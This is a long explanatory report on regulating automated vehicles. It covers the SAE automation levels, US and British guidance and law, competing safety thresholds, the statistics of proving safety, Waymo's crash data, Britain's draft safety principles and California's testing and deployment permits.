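# Policy guidance for deploying automated vehicles: what regulators are advised to do before and after introduction

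## Who advises regulators on automated vehicles, and the terms they use

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do all of the driving, so nobody has to watch the road while the system is on. Companies have tested such vehicles on public roads since about 2009, and since 2020 some have sold rides to the public with no one at the wheel. Most traffic law assumes a licensed human driver, so governments have to decide who may put an automated vehicle on the road, how safe it must be first, what its maker must report afterwards and who pays when it hits someone.

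Research institutes, transport departments, law reform bodies and expert committees have been publishing advice on those decisions since 2014. Their documents differ a great deal in authority. One set of recommendations led to an Act of Parliament, while others don't bind anyone, including the government that published them. The documents also use overlapping terms for the same vehicles, so this section begins with the terms.

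### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published a scale of driving automation since 2014. The scale is based on the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and reacting to them from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire task. Driver assistance performs part of it, usually steering and speed control, and relies on a human to pay attention as well.

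Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers cannot take over in an emergency, so the automated driving system (ADS) has to handle everything, including its own failures. Ford's BlueCruise feature keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A camera checks that the driver is watching the road, because the driver must catch whatever the system misses. The two rides may feel alike for miles at a time, but a human is driving the Ford the whole way. Brand names are a poor guide to this difference, since Tesla has sold driver assistance under the name Full Self-Driving.

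SAE's six levels classify features by this division of labour. The table condenses SAE's 2018 wording, which the U.S. Department of Transportation reprinted that year in its policy statement *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The human | Everything, perhaps with warnings from the car |
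| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, while the system steers or controls speed | All the rest of the task |
| 2 | Partial automation | The human, while the system steers and controls speed | Watch the road and do the rest |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The ADS, in some conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High automation | The ADS, in some conditions | Nothing, even if the system asks |
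| 5 | Full automation | The ADS, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but policy writers mostly use it for Levels 1 and 2. The distinction that matters to them is between Levels 2 and 3. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS) in its March 2026 report to Congress.

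Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which reached American customers in 2023, shows why Level 3 is an awkward case. It drove itself in slow, dense highway traffic at up to 40 miles an hour. The person behind the wheel could watch a film but had to take over within seconds of being asked. The system was an ADS because nobody needed to watch the road, but unlike the Zoox, it still required someone awake and sober in the driver's seat.

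A feature's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it. Drive Pilot's domain was the slow highway traffic just described. A robotaxi's might be the streets of one mapped district, in any weather short of heavy snow. The level does not specify the domain. A shuttle that circles a car park and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4, so a regulator who knows only the level knows very little about either. A higher level also does not mean a safer vehicle, because the levels describe what the human and the system are each supposed to do, not how well the system does it.

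British law does not use the numbered levels. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle "travels autonomously" when equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. This puts the boundary in much the same place as the American one, between Levels 2 and 3, but a court can apply it without an engineering standard. The Act has a separate term, "user-in-charge", for someone like the Drive Pilot user, who is not driving but must be ready to.

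### Where driverless services run

Many privately owned cars already have some automation, but vehicles that relieve the driver of part or all of the responsibility generally run only as specific services in select US cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the first such service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

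On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a package of measures that included permission for Zoox to deploy its robotaxis commercially, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Freight is further behind. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Its competitor Kodiak says it is on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026 (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*).

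In late July 2026, the trade site FleetPoint reported in its *Autonomous Vehicles Archives* that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, and Lyft, the American ride-hailing firm, had begun testing robotaxis in London. The distinction between a test and a service has legal consequences on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Guidance, proposals and law

The legal force of a government policy document is easy to misread because such documents look official whether or not they are binding. In the United States, a federal vehicle safety standard binds manufacturers once NHTSA has issued it as a final rule. Before that, the agency normally publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking with draft text and takes comments. Sometimes it first issues an *advance* notice, which may contain little more than questions. Neither notice obliges a company to do anything. Guidance is separate from this process, and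 an agency can publish or withdraw it without the steps that a rule requires.

Some binding instruments are narrower than a rule. The Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires the companies it covers to report certain crashes. An exemption releases one company from particular standards, usually with conditions.

Vehicles without steering wheels show how guidance, standards and exemptions fit together. In 2018 the department affirmed its authority to write standards that would allow such designs. Companies still could not sell them, because the standards then in force assumed a human driver who needed controls. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, lists eleven standards that NHTSA is now revising or proposing to revise, from windshield wiping to brakes. Zoox received permission through a company-specific exemption, eight years after the guidance and before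 the general rules were in place. The exemption is the first that NHTSA has granted for the commercial use of purpose-built robotaxis.

Truck regulation has moved even more slowly. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking and bus companies, began asking the public in 2018 how its rules should treat automated trucks, and Lockridge dates the agency's latest advance notice to 2023. The agency had scheduled a proposed rule, which would not be final, for August 2026 but had not published it by early September.

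Legislators borrow wording from non-binding guidance, and companies read it for hints of what a regulator will investigate. Fischer, a lawyer, advises clients in the industry to treat the department's latest strategy as a sign of its "enforcement posture", even though the strategy creates no obligations.

### The advisers outside government

The oldest guide in regular use is RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers*, by James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra and colleagues, published in January 2014 and revised in 2016. RAND is a nonprofit research institute with no regulatory powers, so its advice is not binding. Both editions came out before any public driverless service existed, so the authors had to rely on forecasts where a writer today can use crash records.

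In Great Britain, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on automated vehicles. Parliament created these independent bodies in 1965 to propose law reforms. After three rounds of consultation, they published a joint report in January 2022. A Law Commission report does not change the law by itself, but this one led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which adopts much of the report's scheme. That gives the report a standing no American guide has. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and in 2025 ministers were aiming to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

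The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee was closer to senior government officials but had less effect on legislation. The US Secretary of Transportation appointed its members from industry, universities, labour and public agencies to advise on new technology, including automation. The Secretary may ignore the recommendations of such committees. This one delivered its report in December 2024, a month before the administration that had appointed it left office.

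The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions with a congressional charter to advise the US government. They publish several kinds of document under one name, so "a National Academies report" is the phrase readers most often misunderstand. People usually have in mind a consensus study, for which the Academies appoint a committee, give it a written task and send its draft to outside reviewers. The committee members are jointly responsible for the findings and recommendations.

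NCHRP Report 845 (2017) sets out policy and planning options for state and local agencies. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which state transport departments sponsor and the Academies' Transportation Research Board manages, hires contractors to study practical problems. Johanna Zmud of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute led the team for this report. A panel supervised the work, but the conclusions are the contractors' own. One of the contractors, Nidhi Kalra, had also co-written the RAND guide, so where the two documents agree, they should not count as two independent opinions.

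Circular E-C284 (2023) has even less weight as advice, because it summarises panel discussions and each remark is the view of whoever made it. The title of the 2026 volume *Transforming Transportation* does not show what type of publication it is. Its recommendations are a committee's consensus if the front matter lists an appointed committee and its statement of task, but not if it lists a contractor or the speakers at a meeting. Readers should check this before quoting the book as the Academies' position.

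Cities and states also commission or write their own advice. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Clark, Lappin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American regulation for the District of Columbia, which wanted a basis for its own rules. City transport officials lobby through their association, NACTO.

### The American series and "America Leads"

The U.S. Department of Transportation has repeatedly restated its policy on automated vehicles in numbered versions. The first, the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, combined guidance for manufacturers with a model policy for states and a review of the department's legal powers. The department's archived web page *Automated Vehicles* presents it as a framework for "safe and rapid deployment".

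According to the Center for Automotive Research's *What's New in Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the federal policy issued a year earlier in September 2017. The new guidance was entirely voluntary. It encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own safety and offered state legislatures a set of best practices. AV 3.0, issued in October 2018, reprinted the SAE levels and extended the policy to trucks, buses and roads. In AV 3.0, the department wrote that it was building on the 2017 guidance without replacing it, and that it preferred voluntary guidance to "regulations that could stifle innovation".

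AV 4.0 followed in January 2020. The department wrote it jointly with the White House, and it covers 38 federal agencies and commissions, though the statement of policy takes up only the first five pages (Eno Center for Transportation, *Administration Releases AV 4.0 Document*). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) named American leadership in the technology, along with safety, security and privacy, as aims of the whole government. A year later, in its Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) gave itself three tasks: to promote collaboration and transparency, to modernise regulation and to prepare the transport system.

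The series then stopped for four years. The present administration calls this a period of "policy inaction", which is fair only if strategy documents are all that count. During those years, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order and, in 2022, amended its occupant protection standards to account for vehicles without manual controls. Both were binding, unlike the numbered documents.

The statements resumed in April 2025 with NHTSA's AV Framework. Transportation Today, in *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*, gives its three priorities as safety, the removal of regulatory barriers and commercial deployment. On September 3, 2026 the department published the strategy that now governs its work, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), which concentrates on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P.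 Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), announced four goals:

- **Prioritize safety**, with guardrails that include the first federal standards for how competently an automated vehicle drives.
- **Provide regulatory certainty**, by modernising existing rules, removing unnecessary barriers and making procedures more predictable.
- **Promote American innovation**, by expanding commercial passenger and freight services at home and promoting US interests abroad.
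- **Facilitate interoperable corridors**, by bringing national stakeholders together so that vehicles can cross state lines without friction.

Most of this resembles the department's six principles from 2018, which also began with safety and included modern regulations and consistency between states. The main change is in the competence standards, because the department relied on voluntary measures in AV 3.0 and now plans minimum requirements for the driving itself. The plan is at its earliest stage. NHTSA is still preparing an advance notice, and Lockridge thinks final requirements are a long way off.

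According to Fischer, the strategy supersedes the department's series of policy statements that began in 2016 and builds on the 2025 framework, which therefore remains in place. The strategy would replace the 2016 policy, the 2017 guidance, AV 3.0, AV 4.0 and the 2021 plan, at least as statements of what the department intends. It is less clear how far it can replace AV 4.0, because the White House co-wrote that document and most of the agencies it covers do not report to the department.

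NHTSA is preparing a successor to its 2017 guidance. Fischer expects it to cover remote operation, software updates, emergency responders and safety management systems. Until it appears, a company that wants the agency's detailed voluntary advice on an ADS has little besides the nine-year-old text. NHTSA is also revising the 2025 framework and has asked for comments. City officials sent theirs in September, and their main point is in the title of NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

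## How safe a vehicle should be before it is introduced

Before a regulator can approve or refuse an automated vehicle, someone has to decide how safe it must be. The official guides and laws contain four different thresholds, often in similar words. A vehicle can pass one and fail another, so a minister's promise that automated vehicles will be "safer than human drivers" doesn't settle which threshold they must meet.

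### Four thresholds

RAND's guide for policymakers recommends permitting automated vehicles once they are better than the average human driver. That average is human drivers' total crashes divided by the total miles they drive, so it includes the crashes of people who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which leaves careless and incompetent drivers out of the comparison. British courts already apply a similar standard, because a motorist who drives below the level expected of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving.

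The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk. This is an engineering test of whether the maker has found the foreseeable hazards and dealt with them as far as could reasonably be expected. A crash rate is only part of the evidence, and the approval authority has to judge the rest. The UN text overlaps with the British one, though. Britain's Department for Transport (2026), in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*, quotes a passage that calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

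The Act also has the wider aim of making road safety in Great Britain better with automated vehicles than it would have been without them. This threshold applies to all traffic, so whether it is met depends on how many miles the new vehicles drive and whose journeys they replace.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers cover 100 million miles a year and have 400 injury crashes, or 4 per million miles. The careful and competent drivers among them have 2.5 per million. A company introduces robotaxis that have 3 per million, and a software update later cuts that to 2.2. The robotaxis drive 20 million miles a year. Half of those miles replace human driving, and the rest are trips that people used to make by train or miles driven empty between passengers. The robotaxis also have a rare fault that sometimes makes them fail to detect cyclists approaching from the right after dark. The company has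 a fix but has not installed it.

| Threshold | At launch (3 per million miles) | After the update (2.2 per million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | Passes | Passes |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Fails | Passes |
| Free of unreasonable risk | Fails, because of the known fault | Fails until the company installs the fix |
| Better road safety overall | Fails, with 420 crashes a year instead of 400 | Fails, with 404 instead of 400 |

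In the last row, human drivers have 360 injury crashes over their remaining 90 million miles after the update, and the robotaxis have 44 over their 20 million. The city ends up with four more injury crashes than before, even though each robotaxi drives more safely than the people it replaced.

The gap between average and careful driving is large in real life too. About 30 per cent of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. RAND's researchers used an overall rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Without the drunk-driving deaths, the rate drops to about 0.76, ignoring the small share of miles that people drive drunk. A vehicle 10 per cent safer than average would have a rate of 0.98, nearly 30 per cent higher than the rate for sober drivers.

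### The argument for early introduction

The best-known argument for a low safety threshold is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They tried to answer a question that Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, had asked at a symposium in 2016. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Rosekind told the audience that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

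RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared three policies. Under Improve10, a government allows automated vehicles into general use when they are 10 per cent safer than the average American driver. Under Improve75 and Improve90, it waits until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The study modelled 500 scenarios, which differed in when the vehicles arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved.

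Improve10 saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over the long term in every combination the researchers explored. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reported that the savings could reach thousands of lives in the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The argument has four premises:

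1. Human drivers will go on killing tens of thousands of people a year while regulators wait.
2. Each mile that passes from an average human to a slightly safer machine prevents a small fraction of a death.
3. Vehicles that enter use earlier also spread earlier and improve earlier.
4. A policymaker should prefer whichever policy leads to the fewest deaths in total, whoever dies and whatever kills them.

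The premise about human drivers is beyond dispute, since 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024. The premise about safer miles follows almost directly from arithmetic, as long as the vehicles replace miles people would have driven and don't add new ones. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

A much simpler model than RAND's shows how much depends on adoption. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. Automated vehicles drive 2 per cent of miles in their first year on sale, and their share rises by 2 percentage points each year after. They are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver in years one to five and 75 per cent safer from year six, whether or not anyone has been using them. One country introduces them in year one and another waits until year six.

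| What happens | Lives saved over 15 years by introducing early | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption begins only when sales begin | 64,200 | 33,000 |
| The country that waited catches up in adoption at once | 64,200 | 63,000 |
| A backlash takes the early vehicles off the road from year four to year eight | 17,300 | 33,000 |

In the top row, early introduction saves 31,200 more lives, but only 1,200 come from the five years when the vehicles were 10 per cent safer. The other 30,000 come from adoption starting earlier. If buyers would quickly adopt a vehicle that was already 75 per cent safer, most of the advantage disappears, as in the middle row. If an early crash made the public afraid to use the vehicles, waiting would have saved more lives.

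According to the Department for Transport, some respondents to the British government's 2025 call for evidence thought people would hold machines to a higher moral and safety standard than humans, and would accept them only if they were a clear improvement. The department also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

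The only large test of a backlash so far had a mixed result. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it judged that the company had held back information about the dragging, and General Motors left the robotaxi business the following year. The loss of trust ended Cruise's robotaxi business, but Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so an industry-wide shutdown looks less likely than assumed in the bottom row. Cruise's conduct after the crash also caused much of that loss of trust, and a stricter threshold at introduction would not have changed that conduct.

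Automated vehicles also put people at risk who did not choose to ride in them, such as cyclists. Suppose a town has 100 road deaths a year, 70 of them vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians, and automated vehicles cut occupant deaths to 54 but raise pedestrian deaths to 36. Total deaths fall by 10 per cent, so the vehicles would be allowed under Improve10, even though pedestrian deaths rise by a fifth. Someone who accepts the fourth premise has to call this progress. Many people would not, and it seems reasonable to ask that a safety policy not reduce deaths in one group by increasing them in another. Adding a condition for each group of road users would meet this objection without requiring the vehicles to be nearly perfect.

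The premise that early use speeds improvement is the hardest to settle. Early use may help because a public fleet encounters rare situations that no test designer thought of, and an operator can send a correction to every vehicle at once. But the vehicles can also learn in simulation, or on public roads with a trained person ready to take over, and neither requires a government to lower its threshold for general use. Software also improves faster than hardware. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, so private buyers of an early model could still be relying on its sensors long after better ones had come out. The premise is more convincing for robotaxis, because their operators own the fleet and can retire it.

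Kalra and Groves make a strong case against waiting for perfection. Their case for a 10 per cent threshold is much weaker, because the scenarios all came from the same model, and agreement among 500 of them is little evidence for an assumption they share.

### How many miles it takes to prove

All of these arguments depend on a regulator being able to tell a vehicle that is 10 per cent safer from one that is 10 per cent more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive much further to show the difference than any company could drive before launch.

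Deaths are rare. At 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would often cover tens of millions of miles without killing anyone. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than r, a tester needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5 per cent:

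n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. One death during the driving raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. At the 2024 American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, the requirement with no deaths would be 250 million miles.

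A regulator who required 275 million miles without a death would also reject most vehicles that are only modestly safer than human drivers. A vehicle that is 20 per cent safer would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, and its chance of having none is about 9 per cent. A vehicle that is 90 per cent safer would pass about three times in four. Only vehicles that are far safer than human drivers can be proved safer quickly, and the slightly safer ones that Improve10 would allow are the hardest to identify.

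Showing a modest improvement takes even more miles. If the fleet's measured fatality rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, and the tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the difference is not due to chance, the usual approximation gives about 5 billion miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, attributes this figure to RAND and objects that the calculation relies on the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Young proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection is fair for small counts, but the fleet in this example would have about 43 deaths, and an exact calculation increases the distance only a little. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the Gaussian distribution.

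Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required. They called for new ways of testing and for regulation that could adapt as evidence came in.

Counting less severe crashes provides evidence of safety sooner. Americans suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, roughly 70 times the death rate, so an injury-free fleet would need only a seventieth of the distance, or 3.9 million miles, to provide the same confidence. No busy city fleet will go that far without an injury, but a difference in rates can still be distinguished from chance sooner when the event is more common.

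Judging safety by minor crashes requires the extra assumption that a vehicle with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer fatal ones. This assumption can be wrong, because an ADS might be excellent at avoiding slow collisions in traffic, which cause many minor injuries, but poor at spotting a stationary lorry at 70 miles an hour, which can lead to a fatal crash. Records of human driving are also weakest for minor crashes, because many people never report them.

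### What a driverless fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Waymo has since driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers. The British Department for Transport's consultation relies on peer-reviewed research by Waymo on 56.7 million miles that its vehicles had driven by January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. The fleet had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was 92 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent each for those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists.

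The department gives these percentages without uncertainty ranges, which matter because the underlying counts are small. For example, an insurance study that the department also cites, written by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. It reported nine property claims where human drivers would have produced 78, and two injury claims where they would have produced 26. If the human figures are exact, the 95 per cent intervals from chance alone are about 78 to 95 per cent for property damage and 72 to 99 per cent for injury, so even the low end of each is a large improvement.

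A fleet's 56.7 million miles were too few to draw useful conclusions about fatal crashes. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a better than even chance of causing none.

The choice of human benchmark can change such results a good deal. Waymo's crash research counts collisions regardless of fault, whereas the insurance study counts liability claims, which come closer to measuring blame. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars crash less. When the insurance researchers separately compared them with recent models, the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86 and 90 per cent.

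Both studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, so neither directly tests whether it meets the careful and competent standard. But the margin is wide enough for a rough estimate. If careful drivers had only half the average rate of serious crashes, a fleet 85 per cent below the average would still be 70 per cent below them. On this evidence, Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average driver, and very probably the careful one, on the streets where they operate. The evidence does not show whether the vehicles have faults that Waymo ought to have fixed. Nor does it show whether the service makes the roads safer overall, because that depends on which trips its passengers would otherwise have made.

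Waymo supplied the data for both studies and helped to write them. Peer reviewers can catch a poor method, but they can't audit the company's logs. The miles were driven in a handful of mostly warm American cities, mostly on city streets. The department warns that the findings come from one operator and may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

The choice between 10 and 90 per cent that Kalra and Groves posed largely no longer applies to this one company, because its reported results were close to the stricter figure while its service was still small. The choice still applies to newcomers and to driverless trucks on motorways, where high speeds make serious crashes a larger share of the total.

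### Britain's draft principles

The British government has had to turn a safety threshold into something an official can apply to a vehicle that has driven few or no miles in Britain. The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Lightwood (2026) announced the draft statement to Parliament on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

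The draft sets the threshold at the careful and competent standard and adds ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions;
2. keep control at all times, even when conditions change suddenly;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave in ways that other road users can predict, and signal its intentions;
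6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with everyone on the road, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. respond safely to the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design, and have a strategy for when it may exceed them;
10. take account of the territory where it will operate.

Most of these describe behaviour a driving examiner could watch for. The department derived them from what respondents and members of the public said about good driving. The agency that runs British driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The draft leaves out the handover from the ADS to a user-in-charge, which other parts of the regulatory scheme will cover.

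The sixth principle answers the objection about who bears the risk. It would count against the vehicles in the pedestrian example, even though total deaths are lower. The tenth implies that any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The Waymo studies the department cites to support its threshold would not meet this requirement, because they use American roads and ordinary American drivers.

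#### Why the government chose this threshold

The Law Commissions asked about three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The Commissions therefore recommended that the Secretary of State publish a standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful" in 2022, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent were against.

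The department now gives several reasons for keeping the "careful and competent driver" standard. Such drivers are safer than average, so vehicles that match them should reduce harm. Nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and the behaviours that respondents suggested were mostly those of a careful and competent driver. A stricter rule would also add to what the UN rules require of manufacturers, which could delay vehicles that might save lives. This last reason repeats the RAND argument and has the same weakness, because the harm from delay depends on how fast people would adopt the vehicles, which the department does not estimate.

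It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will cover too few miles in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates vary with the type of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. In any case, casualty figures would only be available after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

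Officials will therefore judge vehicles' behaviour before introduction and outcomes afterwards, and publish a report every year. This is a sensible response to the problem, but it relies on the department's stated belief that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. The invented city shows that the roads might not be safer overall if the new vehicles bring enough extra traffic. The annual report will show this only if it includes figures on total mileage and on the journeys replaced.

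#### What respondents and the public thought

The 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Respondents included eleven safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology developers. No disability group or academic body responded, which is a gap in a consultation about risks to particular groups.

Opinion on the threshold was divided much as it had been before. Critics told the Department for Transport that "careful and competent" was a low standard, and that adopting it suggested the government accepted the present number of deaths. Some wanted automated vehicles to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a human, or to be ten times safer. Supporters thought the standard realistic, and several warned that a higher one would raise costs and drive investment elsewhere. Some industry respondents preferred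 to rely on the safety case that the UN rules require, without any comparison with humans. Respondents agreed much more on fairness. Of the 59 who answered, 85 per cent wanted a principle on equality between groups, and the draft's sixth principle is the result.

*Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops that DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran for the Department for Transport in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants heard from experts, sorted driving scenarios and discussed casualty figures. Before the workshops, 38 per cent of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45 per cent were unsure. Afterwards, 73 per cent thought it was reasonable.

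That rise in support depended on how the organisers explained the phrase "careful and competent". They showed a graph that placed such driving well above the average, as a "golden standard", and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Without this explanation, participants disagreed widely about what the phrase meant. One thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the top 5 per cent. The researchers recommend defining it as the standard of only the very best drivers.

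This reading is stricter than the law supports. In *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the department describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, and a motorist does not have to be among the best in the country to meet it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering another reading for its own assessments, that of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Officials in different countries could therefore apply the same words and approve quite different vehicles. Workshop participants supported a demanding standard, which the draft does not yet guarantee.

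Of the 84 participants, 35 said the evidence they would trust most was independent certification or audits. Another 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants openly distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

#### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The next day ITS UK, an industry association, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft as a foundation for regulation. The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, objected that the draft does not address the competence of the people who maintain, repair and recalibrate the vehicles, as Salisbury (2026) reported on 27 November in *IMI calls for mandatory competence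 in automated vehicle safety rules*. A badly aligned sensor could make a vehicle perform worse than it did when officials approved it, though the department generally holds that matters arising after authorisation belong elsewhere in the scheme.

Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the government would monitor the vehicles once they were in use. The principles were still a draft then. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

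## Testing on public roads and which government permits it

Simulators and closed tracks cannot reproduce everything that happens in traffic, so developers eventually test automated vehicles among people who never agreed to take part. Regulators limit the risk by requiring companies to qualify for each stage of testing and deployment. Companies test first with a trained driver at the wheel, then with nobody there, and only after that may they sell rides. In the United States, the states run this process, and Congress has debated since 2017 how much of this authority to take from them.

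### California's permits

Two California agencies divide the work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which automated vehicles may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry passengers for money. The DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. In its announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it called them the most comprehensive in the nation. A robotaxi company goes through them like this:

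| Stage | Driver's seat | What the company must do first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | Test in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | None |
| Driverless testing | Empty | Drive 50,000 miles with a test driver | None |
| Deployment | Empty | Drive another 50,000 miles without one | Allowed, once the Commission approves |

While the software is immature, the test driver is the main safeguard, and many of the conditions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* concern that person. Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one point on their record and no recent at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years rules them out. The company must train them to recover from hazardous situations and match their experience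 to the maturity of the system they supervise.

The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and give the DMV a description of its safety case and safety management system. A regulator would do well to ask at this stage how the company knows its drivers are watching the road. California's conditions for test drivers do not require a camera to monitor them or a second person in the car, though a company can include these measures in its safety case.

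A car with no one in the driver's seat must be able to bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. Control room staff must monitor it over a link with a backup network, answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car. If a fire chief declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to order its fleet out. The company must also publish a plan explaining how firefighters should approach the vehicle, disconnect its power and cut people out of it.

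Before driverless testing starts, the company notifies the local authorities of the roads it will use, the dates and hours, and the number of vehicles. It does not need their approval. The company has to apply again before it moves into a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A robotaxi company needs 25,000 miles of testing with a driver to support such an application.

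For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds the second 50,000 miles and a requirement that the ADS be unable to operate outside its operational design domain. The company then submits a passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) states that the plan must cover how passengers find the right car, how they reach a person during the ride, and what happens if someone outside is hostile. A company that offers shared rides must also explain how it will prevent assaults. All of these measures must work for disabled passengers.

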